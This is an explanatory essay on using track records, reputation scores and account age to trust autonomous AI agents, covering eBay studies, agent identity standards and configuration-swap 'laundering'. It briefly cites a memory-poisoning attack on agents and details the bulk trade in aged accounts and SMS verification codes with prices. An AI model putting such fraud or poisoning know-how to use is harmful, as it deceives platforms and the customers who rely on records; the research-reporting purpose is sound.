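# Track records and account history as grounds for trusting autonomous AI agents

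## What a track record is meant to show

AI agents are programs, built on an AI model, that act on their own to pursue a goal, for example by paying for a service, posting a message or submitting code. Many of them now deal with strangers, who usually look to a track record for a reason to trust them. Suppose a company's purchasing software needs a batch of invoices translated, and two unknown agents offer to do it at the same price. One has 500 good ratings, and the other opened its account yesterday. The software has no other information about them, and almost anyone would tell it to pick the agent with the 500 ratings. Whether that is good advice depends on what produced the ratings, and an agent's ratings can come about in many ways that a human translator would find hard to arrange.

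The word "agent" can refer to an operator, an identifier or a configuration. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it. The identifier is the name, account, cryptographic key or wallet address by which others recognise the agent. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine the agent's behaviour. A track record consists of the past actions and outcomes attached to an identifier, and a reputation score is a number computed from that record or from other parties' ratings.

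The 500 ratings belong to the identifier, the configuration will do the translating, and the operator will presumably receive the money. A human translator is all three, but for an agent they can be separate. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) starts from this possibility. It describes a language-model agent as an assemblage of parts, where a change to any part may change how the agent behaves.

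An average score also doesn't show how many ratings it is based on, since three perfect ratings and 500 perfect ratings give the same average. The economic model of agent markets in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore tracks both the level of a reputation and its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. The model assumes that customers send more business to an agent when either one rises.

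### Where agents deal with strangers

Many of the payments AI agents make are too small for a person to bother with. The best-known channel is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource within an ordinary web request. A developer loads an agent's wallet with digital dollars, and the agent buys data, computing power or a code check without needing approval for each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the crypto company Coinbase incubated. In mid-2025 the running total stood at roughly 1,500. It had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

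That count overstates how much agents trade, because any script can make an x402 payment and leave the same trace as an agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) started with all the money that the firm TRM Labs could trace through x402 on three blockchains, about $52.7 million. Hodge then removed addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together made up roughly half of the total. Of the remainder, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like it came from agents. The test may undercount agents, since one that keeps buying the same service at the same price would look like a script, but the market is still small in dollar terms.

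Agents turn up in shops, forums and software projects too. Mastercard's head of product called the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for shopping by software (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site populated only by AI agents. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the hosting site GitHub and found that 17.8% carried a visible sign of an agent. That figure excludes agents that leave no visible sign.

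### Informing and disciplining

A track record can help a buyer tell good partners from bad ones. It can also give its holder a reason to stay honest, because the holder fears losing it. Economists often call both of these "reputation", but Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, argues that they are very different mechanisms. The first leads buyers to believe that a seller has some quality, such as competence, while the second leads them to expect the seller to behave in a certain way because it would lose too much by doing otherwise.

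A track record informs buyers by changing how likely they think it is that an agent is good. Suppose half of all translation agents are careful and botch one job in 100, while the other half are careless and botch five in 100. A buyer who cannot tell them apart starts with a 50% chance that an agent is careful. Ten good ratings in a row raise that to only about 60%, but 500 in a row raise the odds to roughly 900 million to one. Nobody should be that sure about a stranger's software. The arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be in its assumptions: that one unchanging agent did all 500 jobs, that real and separate customers rated them, and that the next job is like the earlier ones.

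Real records do carry this sort of information. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) examined one day of sales in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and nothing else, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating. Among sellers with positives in the same range and one earlier blemish, the rate was 2.5%, though this was only 7 of 280 sales, so the exact figure deserves little weight. For sellers with 500 or more positives, one blemish made no detectable difference. Neither group had any problems in over 300 sales each.

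Discipline works through the future. In Cabral's simplest model a buyer will pay 1 for a product that works and 0 for one that doesn't, and cannot check before paying. Making it work costs the seller an effort $e$, which is less than 1. If they meet only once, the seller does best to take the money and skip the effort. The buyer can see this coming and offers nothing. Now let them deal again and again, with buyers who walk away for good after the first failure. An honest seller earns $1-e$ in every period. If $\delta$ is what a unit of next period's income is worth today, the whole stream is worth $(1-e)/(1-\delta)$. A cheat collects 1, once. Honesty pays when

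$$\frac{1-e}{1-\delta} \geq 1,$$

which comes down to $\delta \geq e$. With an effort cost of 0.6 and a $\delta$ of 0.9, the honest stream is worth 4 and cheating is foolish. With a $\delta$ of 0.5 the stream is worth 0.8, and the seller cheats.

Sellers are harder to keep honest when good products sometimes break. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of them do. Buyers who left forever after one breakdown would drive out every honest seller, so Cabral has them stay away for a limited time and then come back. A punishment of this kind can keep sellers honest only if $\delta > e/(1-\alpha)$. If a fifth of good products fail, the threshold in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.75. This matters for AI agents because they often fail at tasks without anyone having cheated.

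All sellers in this model are alike, so buyers learn nothing about a seller from its record. The record keeps sellers honest only because they fear losing it. A record can just as well be informative without influencing behavior. If an agent has a fixed configuration and its operator never looks at its ratings, a long record gives a good estimate of its error rate, but the risk of losing that record has no effect on how the agent behaves.

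The two jobs can also conflict, because a bad rating that warns buyers can weaken a seller's reason to behave. Cabral and Hortaçsu, in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, model an eBay seller who receives a first negative rating. With a less valuable reputation to protect, the seller makes less effort and so receives further negative ratings faster. Their data from eBay broadly fit this model.

Researchers disagree about how much track records improve a working market by pushing out bad sellers and how much by making sellers behave better. The best evidence comes from a rule change at eBay. Until May 2008, sellers could punish a complaining buyer with a bad rating, and in one large sample they did so 37% of the time. After eBay took that power away, complaining became safer, yet negative ratings fell by half and disputes by 17%. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui,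 Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) attributes 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers losing market share or leaving, and the rest to sellers raising their quality. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) had studied the same change, found no extra exit, and concluded that sellers had mainly started behaving better.

Hui and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the earlier sample followed sellers who had already been active for more than a year and who rarely quit. Counting exits also misses bad sellers who stay but sell far less, such as one who drops from 300 sales a month to three. When they ran their own method on the other team's data, it still attributed 48–58% of the improvement to bad sellers shrinking or leaving. They call this split a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the exact shares are uncertain. But both teams found that the remaining sellers improved, and it seems safe to say that eBay's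 records both reduced bad sellers' sales and led the remaining sellers to do better.

### The price of a good name on eBay

None of this establishes how much buyers will pay for the record itself. Sellers with better records may also write better listings, answer questions faster or stock better goods, and an ordinary price comparison can't separate these effects. Resnick and colleagues separated them with a field experiment. One team member, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative. Swanson created seven new seller names with no history and put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. The team randomly assigned one lot in each pair to the established name and the other to a new one. The two auctions ran in different weeks, with the same starting price and the same service. The listings differed slightly in style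 so that buyers would not notice the link.

The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, the team estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Known former customers made up 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots, against 11% for the new names, so the team could not rule out that some or all of the premium reflects personal experience with Swanson rather than the public score.

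More surprisingly, a smaller follow-up found that complaints had no measurable effect. The researchers used made-up accounts to buy lots from three of the new names, then left one or two complaints on each saying that the goods did not match the description. They sold another 35 matched pairs, with one half of each pair under a name with complaints and the other under a name without. With so few sales they could have missed a modest effect, but their main guess is that most buyers looked at the net score on the listing, which hardly differed, and never clicked through to the details.

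An 8% premium is small, but the paper suggests that it may still be enough to keep sellers honest, because a seller collects it on every sale and can lose it quickly. This is the same logic as Cabral's. However, the experiment measures how buyers respond to a record, and here the record misled them. The same dealer packed every parcel, so buyers who avoided the new names or paid extra for the old one gained nothing in quality or service.

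### Five conditions

Choosing an agent for a job because its account has done well requires some assumptions. Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions for a working reputation system, including a persistent identity, behaviour that others can observe and a subject that experiences sanctions as a harm. They conclude that language-model agents cannot meet these preconditions and that reputation is the wrong tool for governing them. That is a strong claim about governance in general. A buyer choosing between two accounts relies on five conditions, each of which can hold or fail separately.

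1. *Continuity*: what acts now is what built the record. An operator could earn 500 ratings with an expensive model and then move the account to a cheap one overnight, under the same name. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) counts model updates among the things that weaken the hold of past conduct on an agent, and treats the strength of that hold as partly a choice of whoever designs the protocol.

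2. *Independence*: the parties vouching for the agent are separate from it and from each other. Swanson's seven new names looked like seven sellers, and no bidder is known to have noticed otherwise. When someone runs many identifiers that pass for independent parties in this way, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack.

3. *Genuineness*: the entries reflect real dealings. The complaints in the eBay follow-up came from people who had no complaint, and they sat in the sellers' profiles like any others. The same question arises for ratings in the public agent registries of ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard live since January 2026.

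4. *Something to lose*: losing the record costs more than cheating gains. The other conditions mostly concern what a record can tell a buyer, while this one carries the discipline. An agent that is holding $50,000 of a customer's money, and whose operator could rebuild its record for $200, has little to fear from a bad rating, especially if the operator can simply drop the old name and return under a new one (whitewashing). Gatta and colleagues add a complication: a better reputation brings in more business, so there is more to lose and also more to steal.

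5. *Predictiveness*: past conduct tells us something about the next task, which may be larger or of a different kind. A buyer who hands over a 300-page contract on the strength of 500 one-page invoices is betting that skill and honesty on the small jobs carry over to the big one.

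## What the record is attached to: key, operator or model

Suppose the translation agent's operator switches it overnight to a cheaper model and cuts its long instructions, which said to check every figure twice, to a single line. The account name, web address, payment wallet, cryptographic key and score all stay the same. Customers still see 500 good ratings, but none of those ratings are for the model and instructions now used to translate their invoices.

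The score will be slow to show the difference. If the new configuration botches one job in 20, and each of those gets a bad rating, the average will still be about 99.2% after another 100 jobs.

When an operator releases a new version of an agent under the same account, the old ratings keep some value because the operator is the same. An operator that ran a careful agent for a year probably knows how to test one, and it will lose business if the new version does badly. If the operator sells the account, customers can't count on that experience or incentive. The value of a record after a change therefore depends on whether the identifier is tied to the operator, the configuration, or only whoever holds the key.

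Gatta and colleagues treat the operator as most important. A conventional platform can suspend an account, keep its history and demand a verified payment method or business credentials, so misconduct can have consequences for the people behind an account beyond a lower rating. On a public blockchain, everyone may be able to see an agent's past dealings without anyone knowing who is accountable for them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour, whereas most proposals bind two or three of these.

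### What the proposals bind

Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for AI systems that would work somewhat like aircraft tail numbers. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the identifier persists over time and links a system to its deployer, safety certificates and incident history. Hu and colleagues object that an agent's configuration can change silently, while an airframe is physically stable and modifying it leaves traces and requires a new certificate. They are right about today's agents. But their objection also suggests that tail numbers are useful largely because someone has to inspect an aircraft after it is modified. Agent identifiers could come with the same requirement if anyone could detect when an agent had been modified.

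In authenticated delegation, which South and colleagues proposed in 2025, a person issues a credential that lets an agent act for them and that other services can check. A draft led by Kasselman (June 2026) would do this with OAuth, the system that already lets people give one app limited access to their account on another. Such a credential can show that a customer allowed an agent to spend $200, but not that the agent will spend it well. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing credentials suit a single organisation and a few hand-offs, but can't adequately express or verify authority that passes from agent to agent across several organisations.

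Websites mostly identify bots by their network address or the name they give, and anyone can fake the name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that every request from a bot carry a digital signature made with its provider's private key. The signature covers the site's address, states when it was made and when it expires, and points to a public key that the site can fetch to check it. This stops impostors, but the signature identifies the provider, so the translation operator's signature would still be valid after the swap. A request can carry several signatures, such as one from an agent and one from the remote browser it uses. Meunier and Major note that these record who signed what, but don't show that one party authorised the other.

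*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme based on domain names. It starts from the problem of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and can't tell the real one from a fake with a similar address. Under ANS, a registration authority checks that the applicant controls a domain, then issues a certificate for a name that combines the domain with a version number. The registration goes into a log that nobody can alter afterwards. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration.

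An honest operator's swap would therefore appear in the log, but the log records only what operators declare. Courtney and colleagues themselves describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. ANS includes a monitor that compares an agent's live domain records and public description with the logged ones, but the model can change without changing either. Sine (2026) writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, a domain seller that contributed to ANS. The claim goes further than the draft, which offers proof only of which version an operator declared, and when.

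ANS does better on changes of ownership. The registration authority rechecks control of the domain at every renewal and version change, a monitor checks the public record of who registered it, and the authority must revoke the old registration once it detects a change of control. Sine imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and steers it toward recommending the supplier's own products. These checks should catch the sale if the domain passes to a new owner. If the supplier bought the company that owns the domain, the registered owner would stay the same and probably nothing would flag the sale.

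The ERC-8004 identity registry gives each agent a transferable token on a blockchain. The token has an owner, a wallet and a link to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service address.

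The owner can point the token to a new file at any time, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a public explorer for the registry. Ratings stay with the token even through a sale, so a company that buys an agent also gets its history. A sale does clear the wallet the agent signs with, and the blockchain keeps every earlier link, so a careful customer can detect either change. But the translation operator can change what runs behind the same service address without a sale or a new file. A developer raised this gap in the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, pointing out that the language model isn't part of an agent's signature. According to an early text of Ethereum's standard, registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. That text leaves both to ratings and independent checks,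 but as of May, Xiong and colleagues had found no live registry for the independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

"Know Your Agent" takes its name from the "Know Your Customer" rules in banking. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, describes a service that checks the operator's signature, then whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and then its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request for fresh confirmation. Loosemore warns that many agents may carry no credentials, since an agent working in a customer's own browser can look just like the customer. The limits still help in that case, and also when the model is swapped without notice, because a $200 cap applies to any model.

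Some services may only want to know that a human is responsible for an agent. A proof of personhood links a key to one living person, ideally without revealing who it is, which lets a service limit how many accounts each person can open. ANS accepts an optional biometric link to the responsible party. Such links could help against large numbers of fake agents, but they do little to ensure continuity, because the same verified person can replace a careful configuration with a careless one or lend the credential to someone else.

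Binding an agent to a verified company makes its record harder to leave behind. Under ANS, an operator can register its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, and scoring services can then combine the conduct of every agent registered under that code. If the translation operator abandoned its domain and opened another under the same code, its history would carry over. But the code is optional, so an operator that wants to hide its history can leave it out.

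None of these schemes would reveal the overnight swap if the operator didn't disclose it. Only configuration binding is meant to reveal it, by tying an identity to evidence of the model and instructions actually running.

| Proposal | What it binds together | Who vouches | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for AI systems | A lasting identifier, the deployer, certificates and past incidents | Whoever issues the identifier and certificates | A new model or new instructions after certification |
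| Authenticated delegation | An agent and the permission a person gave it | The person, through a login system | Any change of configuration within the permission |
| Signed web requests | A request and the key of a company or product | The provider that publishes the key | A new model, new instructions or a different user |
| Domain-based names (ANS) | A domain and a declared software version | A registration authority for the domain, the operator for the version | Undeclared changes, and perhaps the sale of the whole company |
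| ERC-8004 identity registry | A token, its owner, a wallet and a registration file | The owner, with a public log of changes | Anything that changes behind the same service address |
| "Know Your Agent" checks | A request, its operator and a person's permission | The operator and the person | A new configuration, and agents that don't declare themselves |
| Proof of personhood | A key and one living person | The issuer of the credential | A new configuration, or a borrowed credential |
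| Verified operator | An agent and a legal entity | A company register or certificate authority | A new configuration, or new owners of the same company |
| Configuration binding | An identity and the software that is running | A chip maker or a mathematical proof | Changes in any part that nobody measured |

### Standards work in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on authenticating bots. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page covers ways for a bot to prove which company or product it belongs to. It excludes authenticating the end user, connections between agents, and "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots". A finished standard could therefore let track records be attached to a verified company or product, but someone else would have to build the records. The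 group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but in late June the protocol was still an individual draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google.

Other groups are adapting existing tools for ordinary software. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes giving agents their own identities and credentials through WIMSE, the IETF's work on identifying running programs across different systems. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the WIMSE and OAuth groups met jointly at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November and discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. This difference matters for track records because 1,000 copies of an agent could share a single record or have one each.

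Work on tracing responsibility through chains of agents is at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the problem. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan describes an AUDIT session at the November meeting. According to the minutes of a July session on agent protocols (IETF, 2026), one participant was unsure that the IETF is the right place to define such frameworks.

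The April draft of ANS was due to expire on 15 October 2026 unless renewed, but in June the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. Sine described it in November as a Linux Foundation project.

Courtney and colleagues seem premature in expecting verifiable agent identity to become mandatory. They cite the EU's transparency rules and a request for public input on securing AI agent systems, which a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made in early 2026. But an agent can disclose that it is an AI without having a persistent identity, and a request for input is far from a rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in August.

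### The container and the configuration

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation works only if its subject has a lasting identity, can be hurt by sanctions, behaves in broadly the same way over time, and remembers what happened to it. They therefore don't think better identifiers would be enough to make track records work.

They then argue that human beings meet these requirements because they have bodies. Nobody can copy a person, reset them to last week or change their character overnight. Nothing comparable keeps a language-model agent the same, because all its parts can change separately. People other than the operator can also make these changes. Model providers update their systems without notice, and Hu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time using only queries.

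An agent's ratings are attached to an identifier, such as a wallet or a registered name, but its configuration determines its conduct. The ratings can therefore stay high when the conduct changes. Hu and colleagues conclude that a score for such an agent is systematically misleading, and that people who rely on it will give the agent more important jobs than they should. Hu and colleagues also think agents can't durably learn from punishment, so they want to replace reputation with constraints set in advance: proof of the configuration, real-time monitoring, and automatic restriction or shutdown when an agent departs from its declared behaviour.

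They call exploiting this gap laundering and describe three kinds. In config-swap laundering, an operator keeps the agent's name but replaces its model, instructions or tools, as the translation operator did. Clean-slate laundering is whitewashing, in which a fresh copy of the agent starts under a new name. In fork laundering, someone clones a trusted agent, for example by training a model on its answers, then modifies the clone and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

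The swap is the most serious of these for someone who relies on records, because a good record stays in place but becomes misleading. After a clean slate, the customer sees an empty record, and human sellers can open new accounts too. A fork creates a clone with a new name and no ratings, so it fools only people who judge an agent by how it behaves or by which agent it claims to be.

The argument shows that a record can stop matching an agent's conduct, but not that it usually does. That depends on how often configurations change and how much the changes affect conduct. RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of agents, succeeded with persistent identities, stable configurations and no attackers. Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation that reputation works when its preconditions hold, and say that the open web doesn't meet them. If so, reputation's failure there depends at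 least partly on conditions that operators and platforms could change, so their phrase "structurally inapplicable" is too strong.

### Corporations and operators

Companies, like AI agents, have no bodies, yet their reputations still seem to be useful. A restaurant chain can keep its name while replacing its cooks, suppliers and recipes, and diners still learn something from last year's reviews. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation ultimately depends on people, because shareholders can lose wealth, executives can face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs.

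This answer concedes that a reputation can attach to something that has no body and whose parts all change, as long as some people remain who stand to lose from its bad conduct. An agent with a known operator fits that description. If the translation operator installs a bad model, customers leave and its owners lose money, just as the restaurant's owners would. But the agent's record is a weaker guide because the agent can change faster and less visibly. A restaurant chain can't replace every cook overnight, at almost no cost and without anyone noticing, so its old reviews go out of date more slowly.

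Hu and colleagues also consider holding the operator accountable. They accept that this works for today's hosted services, which have identifiable operators. They argue that it works less well as agents delegate to other agents, because some person ends up taking the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. They think it fails completely for agents with no operator, such as abandoned agents that are still running or agents that pay their own costs from wallets they control.

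How much this matters depends on how common such agents become. Hu and colleagues say the web is moving toward them and point to autonomous agents already running on blockchains, but they don't estimate how many there are or how much business they do. Customers can easily protect themselves by refusing any agent without a verified operator or giving it only tiny jobs. The law might also help. Arbel and colleagues (2026) have proposed an "algorithmic corporation", run by AI systems and owned by humans, so that there is always a responsible owner. Hu and colleagues reply that this restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable. A customer may not care, as long as whoever pays for the damage can also change or stop the agent.

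Operator liability mostly serves to discipline operators. It can give the translation operator a reason to choose a good model, but customers can't use it to judge whether the model installed last night is good, because even an honest operator can make things worse by mistake.

### Proving what is running

Configuration binding is meant to supply that missing information. An operator could start by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the agent's model file, instructions and tool settings, and publishing it with the agent's name. Changing even a comma in the instructions would change the hash. But the operator could publish one configuration's hash and run another, so customers also need evidence that the published configuration did the work.

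Hardware can provide some evidence of what software an agent is running. A secure chip measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, so the customer can trust the chip maker instead of the operator. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation welcomed TRACE, an open specification for such evidence from AI agents, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

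Another route is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular program produced a result without revealing the program's private details. Hu and colleagues call such proofs the most serious current effort at configuration binding. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose binding the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain, because they consider static registration insufficient when agents can replace their code. So far they have measured the resources needed to check such proofs in a prototype, and the full process of generating the evidence remains future work.

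Both methods cover only the parts that somebody measures. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of agents in which most relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Such an agent is often a small program that sends text to a model on another company's servers. Evidence about the program can show that it requested a certain model, but the model company would have to supply evidence of which version answered. Without that, even the operator may not know that the configuration has changed.

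Even perfect evidence would not settle which changes to an agent should reset its record. Hu and colleagues want any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and a reset. But if an agent remembers past jobs, its memory changes after every job. Applied strictly, this rule would have reset the translation agent's record 500 times, so the record would never have shown more than one rating. They list this "granularity problem" among their open questions. They also say that an identity reflecting every change in real time is "not realistically achievable", which is a serious problem for their own remedy as well.

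ANS is close to the opposite extreme. Each software change gets a new version number, but a scoring service can add up ratings by domain, so versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 share one history. The 500 ratings would remain after the swap, and a customer checking the log would see at most a new version number.

Resetting the record only after big changes is unreliable because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting "check every figure twice" from an agent's instructions removes only four words but might do more damage than switching to a new model. Operators could also game the rule by turning a careful agent into a careless one through 50 small edits, none of which triggers a reset. Resetting after every edit would let an operator with bad ratings erase them by changing a comma.

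It may be better to keep separate ratings for the operator and the current configuration. Customers could then see, for example, that an operator has 500 good ratings but its new configuration has none, and start the new configuration on small jobs. Bad ratings would stay with the operator through every change, so a trivial edit would not remove them. Customers would still have to decide how far the older ratings apply to the new configuration, and testing both versions on the same invoices would help.

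### The privacy of the people behind agents

A track record needs a lasting identifier that many services recognise, but such an identifier also makes it easier to track a person across those services. Flanagan imagines a person who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals far more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. If different services could link an agent's requests to each other and to its user, they could piece together what that person wants, what they can afford and what they are hiding.

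Meunier and Major's draft addresses this risk by forbidding signing keys tied to a specific person and advising against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless they are strictly necessary. This protects users but makes a record harder to build unless the ratings attach to the provider's domain or company name, which can stay the same while the keys change. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a July 2026 draft, raises the broader concern that identifying each bot may harm the open web, even though it lets a site restrict the ones that misbehave.

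The conflict is probably worse for agents that buy than for agents that sell. The translation agent works for a business, and a public count of its good and bad jobs reveals little about anyone's private life. A personal shopping agent's detailed record would list what its user bought. Such an agent may not need a public record, because the shop mainly needs to know that the payment will go through and that the agent has permission to make it. Flanagan points out that checking an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require knowing who granted it. One-person businesses are harder to protect, because the verified operator is also a private individual, and a record that persists through every change of agent stays attached to that person.

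## Account age and the trade in aged accounts

The simplest fact in any track record is the account's creation date. Many sites use it to restrict new accounts before anyone has rated them, because nobody can make an account age faster. Even a short waiting period keeps out people who treat accounts as disposable, such as a spammer who wants to post today and expects a ban tomorrow.

Platforms also give old accounts more benefit of the doubt. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* that a platform will disable a new account on weak, early signs of misbehaviour but requires much stronger evidence against an older one, because disabling it by mistake would hurt a real user. People will pay for old accounts because they are easier to use and less likely to be disabled.

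### Age rules on large sites

Most sites combine age with some other requirement. Under Wikipedia's user access levels, an account automatically becomes "autoconfirmed" once it is more than four days old and has made ten edits, and can then edit some pages closed to newcomers. At 30 days and 500 edits, it automatically becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit pages on some of the most disputed topics.

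Social media companies have stricter requirements for the volunteers who write notes on misleading posts. According to Meta's *Community notes*, contributors on Facebook, Instagram and Threads need an account at least six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. X has a similar programme with 800,000 contributors. An X representative told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that these contributors also need a six-month-old account and a verified phone number.

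GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes a much milder rule that project owners can switch on for a limited time. It blocks accounts less than 24 hours old unless they have contributed before or are collaborators. This can help against a flood of new accounts, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to wait a day. A stricter setting ignores age and admits only people who have already contributed to the project's main branch.

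The technology forum Hacker News tightened its rules in 2026. In March, a thread asking it to stop new accounts from posting drew more than 600 upvotes. The site's top moderator discussed limiting "Show HN" posts, where people share things they have made. Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) connects this to a wave of low-quality AI-made posts. By May, Hacker News was showing newcomers a notice that attributed a temporary restriction to a "massive influx" and told them to become good contributors first. The notice gave no minimum age or karma (points earned from upvotes). The restriction apparently let some posts through, since one user reported still seeing Show HN posts from new accounts with little karma. Keeping the threshold secret is probably sensible, because it gives sellers of aged accounts no exact target.

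### A thousand accounts wait as fast as one

Nobody can make an account six months old in less than six months. But someone who opens 1,000 accounts today will have 1,000 six-month-old accounts in six months, the same wait as for one. If they open another 1,000 every week, then after the first six months another 1,000 will reach that age every week.

The main cost of letting accounts age is losing any that the platform suspends before they are used. When Thomas and colleagues bought Twitter accounts and left them idle, Twitter eventually suspended only 8%. The median price was four cents. If opening an account also costs four cents and 8% are suspended during the wait, each surviving account costs about 4.3 cents, so ageing adds about a third of a cent.

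Rules that require activity are harder to meet in bulk. To get 1,000 accounts to Wikipedia's higher level, someone would have to make 500,000 edits. AI agents reduce this labour because they can correct spelling all day, but people can still see every edit and might notice a pattern.

Identities on the ERC-8004 registry can also be created in bulk and left to age. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 13,000 registrations on Ethereum on its launch day in January 2026, and all of those identities turned six months old in July. Nearly half of the Ethereum identities they counted came from 446 transactions, one of which created 182. By mid-May, 53% of Ethereum's identities had never had a registration file. Their owners may have been speculating or experimenting, and there is no sign that most planned to sell. But a rule that accepts any identity at least six months old would now accept every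 identity registered on launch day.

### Making accounts in bulk

Thomas and colleagues describe this trade in the most detail, although their description is now dated. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. The merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day. They avoided Twitter's limits on sign-ups from one place by using internet addresses in 164 countries, probably through thousands of hacked computers. They passed email checks by using cheap Hotmail and Yahoo addresses.

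Merchants advertised "pre-aged" accounts as better than new ones. The accounts had typically sat for 31 days before sale, but one merchant's stock had a median age of 323 days, enough to meet a six-month minimum age.

Twitter then used the research to disable about 95% of the accounts that these merchants had registered. The team immediately bought 14,067 more, and 90% were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later the figure was 54%, and the team saw no appreciable rise in prices. The merchants had recovered quickly, but presumably with new accounts. Replacing a 323-day-old account takes 323 days, so a purge does more damage to a seller of aged accounts than to a seller of new ones, provided the platform can find the stock before anyone uses it.

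Phone verification raised prices much more than ageing did. Merchants asked 10 cents for a Facebook account without a verified phone number and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with a verified number. Sellers have since automated this step too, by running "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and renting out numbers that can receive a site's confirmation code.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of those codes. A team led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek built the index and used a year of its data in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*. They identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. As COTSI's *Methodology* explains, a script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock.

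The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The global average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for LinkedIn and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

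These are advertised prices, and the codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the first provider's use of virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block, instead of physical SIM cards. If a seller charged 26 cents per attempt and one in five attempts worked, a verified account would cost about $1.30.

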